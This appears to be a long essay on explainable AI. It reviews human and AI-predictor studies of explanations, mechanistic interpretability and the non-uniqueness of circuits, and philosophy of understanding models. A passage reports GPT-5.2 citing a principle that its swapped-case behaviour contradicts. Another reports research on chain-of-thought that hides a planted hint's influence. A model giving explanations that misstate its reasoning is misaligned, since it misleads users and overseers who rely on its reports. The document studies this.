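In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples as explanations. Their participants, who did not have diabetes, learned about a fictional system that advises patients to take more or less insulin than usual. The researchers wrote the system's rules, such as advising a higher dose after less than 6 hours' sleep and a lower one before more than 17 minutes of exercise. Everyone saw 18 situations along with the system's advice. One group also saw the rule behind each piece of advice, another saw an example from the past, and a control group saw no explanation. Everyone then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and identified the factor that decided it.

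According to *Evaluating XAI*, the rules helped people identify the deciding factor, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict the advice. One possible reason is that people can learn that sleep matters but forget whether a short night calls for more insulin or less. The new situations all used the same factors as the old ones, so even this test required only a small extension of what people had learned.

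*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of the early studies, reports randomized experiments with 3,800 people on models that needed no separate explanation. All the models gave the same outputs, but some used fewer inputs than others, and only some participants could see how the model combined them. People predicted the model's outputs best when they could see how it worked and it used few inputs. They were no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped them, and seeing the model made them worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that predicting the output of a linear model with visible weights is just multiplication. The results support Rudin's case for readable models more than they support explaining opaque ones.

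### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

Researchers usually score explanation methods automatically, without testing them on people, and faithfulness is one of the most common scores. They assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption on 200 university graduates in the UK and the US.

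Each participant saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. A line belonged to class A if it contained a certain peak and to class B if it contained a certain valley. Random bumps of about the same size hid the peak or valley, so participants needed a heatmap to find it. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley. The researchers used no real AI and instead built the classes into the lines, which let them control exactly how much of the highlighted region covered the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, predicted another 20 without it, and then described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

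| Overlap with the right place | People | Average accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy at 70% overlap was 14.6 points lower than at full overlap, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 22.2 points. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, but people at 70% were already close to the 50% they would get by guessing, so they had little accuracy left to lose. This makes the result weaker evidence for Baer and colleagues' interpretation that understanding collapses below some threshold of faithfulness.

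Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Of the 51 people with a perfectly faithful heatmap, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Many of the others did no better than chance. The experiment could not show why a faithful explanation helped only some people. A few participants described only the heatmap ("hot areas") and never mentioned the line under it, which suggests that they did not know how to read it.

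Even among the 23 people who succeeded, only 12 could name the rule, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Perhaps some of the others, like Stuart's ecologists, had learned a skill they couldn't put into words. Or they may have learned how to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI.

Baer and colleagues had no group without a heatmap, so they could not tell whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. Participants could also see a heatmap for every line they had to predict. In practice, a method like LIME produces an explanation only after the model has processed the case, when the output is already available. The experiment therefore measured how well people can read explanations more than whether they can predict the model's output in cases without explanations. Its percentages are also specific to its design, so an overlap of 85% is not comparable to the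 85% agreement between surrogates and models in the study Sullivan cites.

A link between faithfulness and understanding has been hard to find with real explanation methods. Baer and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Julien Colin and others in which people learned from several kinds of saliency map and then predicted a network's outputs. Methods with better faithfulness scores did not clearly help people more, and on some sets of images they helped less. Some methods also produced more cluttered-looking maps, which may partly explain the result.

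### When a language model explains its own answer

Language models can explain an answer after giving it, or write out their reasoning before they answer. Either text may be a poor record of how the model arrived at its answer. It could still be useful if it lets people predict what the model will output next.

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well explanations help people predict what a model will do. Yanda Chen and colleagues defined it for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), and *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user will infer that the model would also answer yes about starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the user, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

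Chen and colleagues measure precision and generality. Precision is how often the answers people infer from an explanation match the model's actual answers. Generality is how widely the explanation applies to other questions. Both measures are needed because precision only counts questions that the explanation bears on. For example, a remark about aquatic animals doesn't indicate what the model would say about eagles, so a question about eagles would not lower the remark's precision. A model could therefore get high precision by writing explanations that imply almost nothing.

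*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some background knowledge. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Each percentage has a margin of error of nearly 4 points even if we treat all the answers as independent, so chance could easily account for the difference. How the researchers altered the question mattered far more. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when a word like "all" became "some", but only 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption of the old one.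 Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve people's predictions, but these figures don't support so strong a claim.

Participants' notes suggest that explanations help when GPT-4 states a criterion that covers the new question. People then applied the criterion and usually predicted GPT-4's answer correctly. Sometimes they instead relied on a detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

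The 2026 experiments on people thus did not change much about what was known in 2020. Baer and colleagues showed that people predict worse with a badly misplaced heatmap than with an accurate one, but none of these studies found a method that reliably makes ordinary people good at predicting an opaque model. Most of the new evidence comes from experiments that do not involve people.

### AI systems in place of human readers

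Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now give the explanation to a second AI system, usually a language model, and ask it to predict what the first system will do. *CoAX* is more cautious. It studies how people reason about explanations, builds a computer model of their strategies, and checks that model against more people.

Hong and Roth tested both people and AI predictors, so their study allows a comparison between the two. Explanations raised the accuracy of a strong AI predictor by about 15 percentage points and of a weaker one by about 30. On the questions that people had also answered, an AI predictor gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

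The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. Five AI predictors saw a model's answer about one person and had to predict its answer about a similar person, who differed in at most two respects. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of possible improvement that explanations delivered:

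gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, which is 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

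Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from the model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer, and roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained. Most of the gain therefore came from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer. The model's own explanations had an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points over the replacements, which they attribute to self-knowledge.

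Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of self-knowledge in a different test. They trained one model on records of its own behaviour and a second model on the same records, and the two predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The models were fairly small, and the test concerned predictions rather than explanations, so both findings may be right.

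Written reasoning can also help a predictor for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had an AI predictor guess how each of three small language models would answer a question about a passage, given an explanation of that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning written before the model answered raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4, though their January study had found no such difference. But the predictor also gained 18 points on average when it used one model's reasoning to predict the other two, compared with 24 when it predicted the model that wrote the reasoning. Much of the reasoning was about the passage, so it helped the predictor with the next question whichever model was answering.

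Hong and Roth also turned feature attributions into sentences. Quoting the most important sentence of the passage raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most important words hardly helped. Having a language model rewrite the attributions as more fluent prose raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so an explanation that reads better may be less useful.

An AI predictor can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave predictors only a description of the task and the names of the possible classes. On several datasets these predictors still matched the model more than 70% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen cases so that the model was wrong about half the time. A predictor that always gave the right class would have scored 50%, so to reach 70% it must have shared at least two-fifths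 of the model's mistakes. AI systems evidently tend to make similar mistakes, which gives an AI predictor an advantage that a loan applicant doesn't have.

Poché and colleagues then hid the class names, so that a profession like "surgeon" became "Class_0". The predictors now needed the explanations, but the highest-scoring explanation revealed which profession each label stood for and nothing about how the model worked.

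Karvonen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by looking for behaviour that is hard to guess. In one example, the language model Gemma misread a line of computer code that produces random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two settings were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases, described a change to the prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether the change would alter the behaviour. They then gave it three interpretability tools, which describe the activity inside the network, but none of them improved its predictions.

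The likely reason is that Opus learned from the tools' descriptions what was present in the network but not what depended on what, a distinction that bears on what philosophers mean by grasping. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused. But when the researchers checked one tool's descriptions for a statement that the feature caused the behaviour, they found one for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues note that their cases all had causes that someone could test by editing the prompt. Anyone who can run such a test does not need a prediction, and the tools may behave differently where no such test is possible.

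### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a zipper or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in XAI in 2021. According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had seen explanations of an AI system felt that they understood it but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

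The prediction experiments show the same gap between confidence and accuracy. In Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they saw explanations, while their accuracy rose by 2 points. In a study by Baer and colleagues, 40% of the participants who saw heatmaps that were only 70% right agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted little better than chance. Among those who saw perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed.

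Baer and colleagues also compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their accuracy. With perfect heatmaps, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.43. With worse heatmaps, they mostly fell to around zero. Self-ratings were therefore least informative for the people with misleading explanations, who most needed a warning. Hase and Bansal had likewise found no evidence that students' ratings of an explanation predicted whether it would help them. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 on their seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points.

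If these results hold generally, a lender cannot test its explanations by asking applicants whether they found them clear. Adding detail may not help either. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material may only make a system seem more trustworthy. It also cites educational research in which people learned by explaining things to themselves, which suggests that a lender could ask applicants to work out a few cases and then show them the answers.

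### Which new cases?

The income-minus-debt surrogate gets 40 of the lender's 1,000 applicants wrong. Someone who knows only the surrogate can still get full marks on a prediction test that includes none of those 40, and a test of 20 applicants drawn at random has a 44% chance of leaving them all out.

Most of the experiments test cases close to the ones they explain. Mayne and colleagues allowed at most two differences between the cases, partly because a predictor facing a very different case would have to rely on its general knowledge instead of the explanation. That is a sensible way to evaluate an explanation, but it does not show whether explanations help people predict the model's decision when an applicant's circumstances change a lot. The tests are also short. Half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished in just over 12 minutes, and some of Hase and Bansal's students had trouble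 remembering what they had learned when they had to use it. A loan officer would have months of practice, and might predict much better or settle on a wrong rule.

Training results suggest that it is hard to improve explanations beyond familiar cases. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded language models for written reasoning that helped an AI predictor. Some questions contained a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and the predictor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Training raised the predictor's score by 35 points, but training on ordinary related questions instead raised it by only about 2. Models trained on hints in favour of an answer also did not learn to report the influence of hints against one.

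For those ordinary questions, Hase and Potts kept only cases where the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor could not succeed by giving its own answer. A lender could build a similar test for people by running the surrogate and the model on thousands of invented applicants and keeping the ones where they disagree. Nobody would need to know about the debt limit beforehand. This works when the explanation is a formula that a computer can run. If a loan officer has explained the model in her own words, someone first has to decide what her explanation implies about each applicant.

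## Is understanding one decision different from understanding the model?

In the prediction experiments, people saw explanations of some decisions and then predicted others. A person can pass such a test only by learning something about the model. Someone who wants to understand a single decision may not need to learn about the model at all. The refused applicant has one refusal to make sense of, and she may never deal with this lender again.

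### How much of the model does one refusal involve?

Páez argues that nobody can understand a decision without understanding the model to some degree. He starts from Grimm's view that understanding-why is grasping a "mini" structure. The man in the greenhouse example would need some grasp of the atmosphere's composition and behavior to say how a volcanic eruption would affect temperatures. That grasp is objectual understanding of the atmosphere, so Páez concludes that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale.

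Philosophers who distinguish understanding-why from objectual understanding often argue that a false account cannot give understanding-why, though it may give some objectual understanding. Páez replies with his example of the engineer and the bridge, and concludes that the two do not differ in this respect either.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant with income 45 and debt 18 only that three thousand more in income would have been enough. Many rules fit that fact, so she cannot tell whether two thousand more in income and one thousand less in debt would also have worked (it would, since 47 − 17 = 30). She therefore seems to understand little about why she was refused.

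Now suppose she learns the income-minus-debt rule but not the debt limit. She can answer the question about 47 and 17, though she wrongly thinks the rule covers everyone. But the limit played no part in her refusal, since she would have scored the same 27 if the lender had abolished it the day before. She therefore seems to understand why the lender refused her, and to misunderstand a different decision when she later takes out a loan for a training course and expects approval.

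Páez's conclusion therefore holds in a modest form. To understand why she was refused, the first applicant needs to understand only the part of the model that applied to her. How much that part must include is a matter of degree. A second applicant, with income 49 and debt 20, also fell short on income minus debt, but one thousand more in debt would have lowered her score by another 19 points. The limit played no part in either refusal, yet someone who didn't know about it would wrongly answer one of the most obvious what-if questions about the second applicant's case.

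Someone can understand a model without understanding a particular decision it made. An engineer who knows the whole rule but has never seen the applicant's figures understands the model but doesn't know why she was refused. Understanding a decision also requires facts about the case, so it is not just a lesser degree of understanding the model.

### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three things a person might know about a computer system: the algorithm it follows, how the code realizes that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run, including the data and machine used.

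A person can understand a model without understanding one of its decisions, or the reverse. Suppose another applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 18, which should give a score of 42 and an approval. A clerk types the debt as 81, the model returns 10, and the applicant is refused. Someone who knew the algorithm and had read every line of code would still not understand the refusal until they looked at the record of the run. Creel's third kind of transparency matters most for understanding a decision, and her first kind matters most for understanding the model.

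Engineers usually have the code for a trained network and can record the run, but they lack the algorithm, because training produced it and nobody wrote it down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a reversal of the usual position in science. A physicist observes a natural system and looks for the mathematics that describes it. People who study networks already have the mathematics, and can repeat any run exactly and alter any part, but they have to experiment to understand it.

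### Why local explanations do not add up

If understanding a decision takes a piece of the model, one might hope to understand the model by collecting enough pieces. The difficulty shows up clearly with saliency maps based on gradients. Such a map is a linear approximation of the model near one input. For the lender's model it amounts to this:

new score ≈ old score + *a* × (change in income) + *b* × (change in debt)

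For the first applicant, *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, and the approximation is exact as long as her debt stays at or below 20. For her neighbour, who has an income of 60 and a debt of 25, both are zero. His score is 10, and a slight change in income or debt leaves it at 10. A gradient map of his case would suggest that neither input matters, although the lender refused him entirely because of his debt. If he paid off 5 thousand, he would score 40.

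The map covers only tiny changes, and it is correct about those. An adviser who collected maps for hundreds of applicants would find only two kinds, one with the values 1 and −1 and one with zeros. She could work out that the model treats two groups differently, and she could narrow down where the border lies by comparing applicants with similar debts. This is practical with two inputs. If a model had 20 inputs and a limit on each, there would be more than a million combinations of high and low values, and she might need a map from each.

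The maps don't show which cases each one applies to, so an applicant can't tell which one covers her next application.

Collecting maps also assumes that each one is reliable. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They checked whether the maps changed when they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and when they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot show what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but some widely used methods failed. They still produced sharp outlines of the objects in the pictures, and people had found such maps convincing because they looked sensible.

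The lesson also applies to newer methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the 2018 result to support the general principle that what researchers conclude about a network depends partly on how they measured it. They point out that methods for studying a network's internal parts have the same weakness, since the results can change with how researchers disturb the network and which score they use.

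### Is it enough to know what goes in and what comes out?

Páez also objects that most explanations of single decisions give only functional understanding. He thinks that anyone who aims for this partly gives up on explaining why a model does what it does, and treats it like an oracle.

His complaint combines two distinctions that we can separate using the lending example. An explanation can cover one decision or the whole model, and it can describe inputs and outputs or the workings in between.

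| | Inputs and outputs | Inner workings |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | With a debt of 18, an income of 48 would have been enough | How the network's units turned 45 and 18 into 27 |
| The whole model | The rule, with its limit at 20 | How the weights produce the sudden drop above 20 |

The two-line rule gives functional understanding, since it leaves out the network's units. But it covers every applicant and lets us answer every what-if question about the score. So the argument that understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model does not show that anyone has to look inside the network.

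Páez might answer that people cannot reach such a rule from the outside. Some tools let a user change the inputs and watch the output, but he denies that this is genuine what-if reasoning, because the user only generalizes from a few results instead of starting from knowledge of how the model works. Yet in the same paper he says that adjusting a lever or an input and watching the effects is a way to begin understanding a system. An applicant who tried fifty well-chosen combinations in an online calculator could discover the limit at 20 and reason from it afterwards. A few trials give only weak evidence, though, and for a large network, any number a user could run may be too few.

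Páez gives three further reasons against settling for functional understanding. The patterns a model learned from past data may not hold in future data, and he thinks people need to understand the model itself to be confident that it has picked up the right ones. Functional explanations are also easy to tailor to what users want to hear, which makes them easy to oversimplify. And if a model's unexpected decision causes harm, nobody can assign responsibility from its past accuracy alone.

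The worry about future data is serious, but it can be addressed without looking inside the model. LIME exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow without using the weights. Even complete knowledge of the weights in the lender's model would not establish whether people with heavy debts will keep defaulting. Any explanation risks oversimplifying. As for responsibility, a court with the two-line rule would know far more than the model's past accuracy and could see exactly which condition the neighbour failed.

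Functional understanding also has advantages, some of which Páez himself reports, citing Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. People seem to find it less demanding than mechanistic understanding and often prefer it. It also covers what a thing is supposed to do, which knowledge of the mechanism alone does not. Someone who knows only the circuit of an alarm clock can tell that no current reached the buzzer, but she must know that the clock is meant to wake her to tell that it has failed. Similarly, an applicant who knows that the score is meant to predict repayment can object if it turns out to depend on her postcode. Páez concedes in a footnote that where little is at stake, as with film recommendations, owners and users may be content with accurate outputs, though he makes an exception for developers.

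His argument is strongest when the model behaves unexpectedly. A rule inferred from inputs and outputs summarizes the cases someone has tried. If the network does something odd for incomes between 71 and 72, and nobody has tested that range, the rule will be wrong there. An engineer who understood how the weights produced the score might predict the odd behavior.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that kind of understanding. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the goal as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. The basic elements are features and circuits. A feature is an interpretable property that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve in a picture. It may be spread over many of the network's units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated properties.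 A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people need to understand the whole system because methods such as LIME each address a narrow question, and their results do not combine into an account of how the system works. They call this "functional understanding", meaning knowledge of how a system's parts are organized, which is almost the opposite of Páez's use of the term. They compare a method like LIME to an EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity but cannot show its structure. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classed the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP went by the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers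 who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases. Testing CLIP on labelled fruit could also have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had thought to try it.

Kästner and Crook find a fuller success in the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each unit in the first five layers, the team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, then sorted the units into families by what these images showed. One family seemed to detect curves. The team traced the connections back towards the input and found that early units respond to simple edges, later ones combine edges into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

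To check whether these units only recognized particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves in different colours, filled and unfilled, and the units responded to all of them. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives the general names for these steps: decomposition into parts, localization of each part's function, and recomposition.

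This certainly produces understanding of a different object, though it may not be a different kind of understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. One network might check an applicant's debt first and stop if it is above 20. Another might always subtract debt from income, then overwrite the result if the debt is too high. The two-line rule is behaviourally faithful to both networks but does not distinguish between them.

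No amount of testing from the outside would distinguish them either. He, Wu and colleagues prove this for two small networks in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026). Signals loop back in one network and pass straight down a chain in the other, but after a fixed delay both give the same outputs with the same probabilities. An experimenter who only set the input and read the output at that delay could never learn which network she had. If she could also record a single unit inside, about 17 trials would give her odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network.

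Understanding one decision and understanding the model have different objects, but that alone does not make them different kinds of understanding. The applicant can grasp, in Grimm's sense, how income, debt and score depend on one another, and Olah's team grasped similar dependencies among edges, lines and curves. The researchers needed far more skill and time, but the mental achievement seems to be the same kind. This fits Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's caution about whether mechanistic and functional understanding differ in more than their objects.

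Looking inside a model also does not automatically lead to better predictions. Kästner and Crook expect it to help people anticipate how a system will behave in new situations, but the three interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve an AI predictor's results. Most results so far are also partial. A local explanation covers a small region of inputs, and a circuit covers a small part of the network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that current work falls short of a holistic understanding of networks. The curve circuit, for example, does not explain how InceptionV1 tells one breed of dog from another. Someone with many circuits would still have to find out how they fit together. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

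Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic interpretability explains models, but people deal with systems that contain models. The lender's network produces the score of 27, while the requirement of 30 may be set in ordinary software that compares the score with a threshold chosen by management. A complete account of the network would then explain the refusal only in part, because it would not cover why the applicant needed a 30.

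### From finding a part to knowing what it does

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by interfering with it, for example by switching off a group of units to see whether the answer changes. Hu and colleagues point out that a change shows the group is causally relevant but doesn't show what its role is. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only for a time. Sudden silencing also upsets other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate effect exaggerates what that region itself contributes.

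An experiment on a small language model shows how easily a unit's role can be mistaken. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the model to choose the right capital city from two options, and looked for the twelve units that mattered most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting twelve random units to zero had almost no effect. This shows that the preference depended on the twelve units, but not that they stored facts about capitals. When Yavuz replaced their values with the values they took on questions about other countries, the model's preference stayed the same. The units had nearly the same values whatever the question, so they could hardly have been carrying information about a particular capital.

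### When many circuits fit

Suppose researchers get past this problem and find a circuit that does the whole task. They may still not have found the mechanism, because others may do the task equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on a network small enough to check every possibility. It computes "exclusive or", which means that it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build this from simpler steps:

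- check that at least one input is 1, and that they are not both 1;
- check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

Méloux and colleagues tested every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these subnetworks as a simple logical step, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, more than 45,000 in total.

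Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. To read the unit as a logical step, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on", which is why so many readings are possible.

| Inputs | Activation | "On" above 0.2 | "On" above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | on | off |
| 1 and 0 | 0.4 | on | off |
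| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | on | on |

With the lower threshold, the unit computes "at least one input is 1", and with the higher one, it computes "both inputs are 1". Both readings are allowed if the later units can be read consistently with each, and they describe different algorithms. Anyone can inspect the weights, which are the same in both cases, but they do not determine which reading is correct.

A stricter test did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and checked whether changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different placements in total. Larger networks had even more explanations. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, so the numbers for such a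 simple task may exaggerate the problem.

The same problem arises in real language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They found one subnetwork that does the task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500. Each subnetwork preferred the right name every time when everything outside it was set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, whereas two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a subnetwork is a genuine way of doing the task but should not be called *the* mechanism.

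When they removed only the first subnetwork, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, although more than nine-tenths of the second subnetwork was still in place. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the leftover connections interfere. In either case, a subnetwork that can do the task alone is not necessarily what does it in the intact model.

Circuits can also differ without being rivals. Any quantity inside a network can be rewritten in other coordinates, as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this always yields another, equally faithful circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or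 rare words. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words, which suggested that the models used separate methods. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in the four larger models a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a real difference in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

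So differences in wiring alone do not prove that the mechanisms differ. This only partly eases the concern about Chen and colleagues' two subnetworks, which have almost no core in common, because Makou and colleagues studied another task in other models and their search did not try to make the circuits differ. We still don't know whether the two subnetworks in GPT-2 perform the same computation in different places.

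Researchers can avoid some of the trouble by making weaker claims. He and colleagues calculate how many interventions are needed to establish a claim about a network's internals with a fixed risk of error. They registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and could certify 220 of them. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, is enough to carry the answer. Such a claim can be true even if several sets would be enough. Sometimes the set was unique. In each of five models that had GPT-2 small's design and differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of heads was enough, while GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. Results therefore depend on the size of the parts, on the test, and on which of several equally accurate networks the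 researchers have.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this attitude with constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good theory must get the observable facts right but need not describe what lies behind them. Physicists, after all, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions.

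The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up much of what was supposed to set mechanistic interpretability apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field partly as the study of what is really in the network rather than of convenient approximations, and they argue that the ideal explanation of a model is unique. A researcher who defends a circuit only because it is useful relies on the same grounds on which Fleisher defends LIME. People would then have to judge the circuit as they judge any surrogate, by what it gets right and where it fails.

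How much this matters depends on what someone wants to do. It makes no difference to the refused applicant which units subtracted her debt from her income, but it can matter to an engineer who has to remove the debt limit. Yavuz found that in many cases two non-overlapping groups of units could each change a language model's answer. If the lender's network also has two circuits that can each impose the limit, the engineer may disable one, test the model on a few applicants, and miss the other, which could still cause the model to refuse the next person with a debt of 25.

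## Can we understand the world through a model we do not understand?

An economist who wants to know why borrowers default is interested in a lender's neural network because it predicts well, and so may have captured something true about borrowers. She has no particular interest in which of its units subtract debt from income. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, call learning about the world this way understanding *with* a model, as opposed to understanding *of* it. It seems natural to assume that she must understand the model before she can learn about borrowers from it.

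Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this assumption is mistaken. She claimed that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through an opaque model is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. If she is right, the economist would do better to collect evidence about borrowers than to study the network's weights.

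### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan begins with a simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. The player repeats this until no coin has to move. By then the coins have usually formed separate blocks, although the rule would have let every coin stay in a mixed neighbourhood.

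This rule is enough to explain how the simulation works, without any facts about cities. Schelling asked whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. To answer his question, we have to interpret the coins as people of different races and the empty squares as vacant houses. The model then provides a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could produce segregation. A how-actually explanation, an account of what does produce it, also requires evidence that real people have such preferences and that these preferences affect where they move.

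Nobody had shown this when Schelling published his model in 1971, so Sullivan holds that it did not yet explain any actual segregation. About twenty years later, the geographer William Clark compared the model with evidence about where people wanted to live and found limited support for it. If he had found that institutional racism accounted for all the segregation, the model would have been just as easy to follow, but it would not have explained segregation in any real city.

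Sullivan argues that the evidence linking a model to the world does not make the model redundant. This seems right for Schelling's model of segregation. A survey could show that people want a few neighbours like themselves, but nobody would guess from the survey that such a mild preference can divide a whole town.

### Which details can stay hidden?

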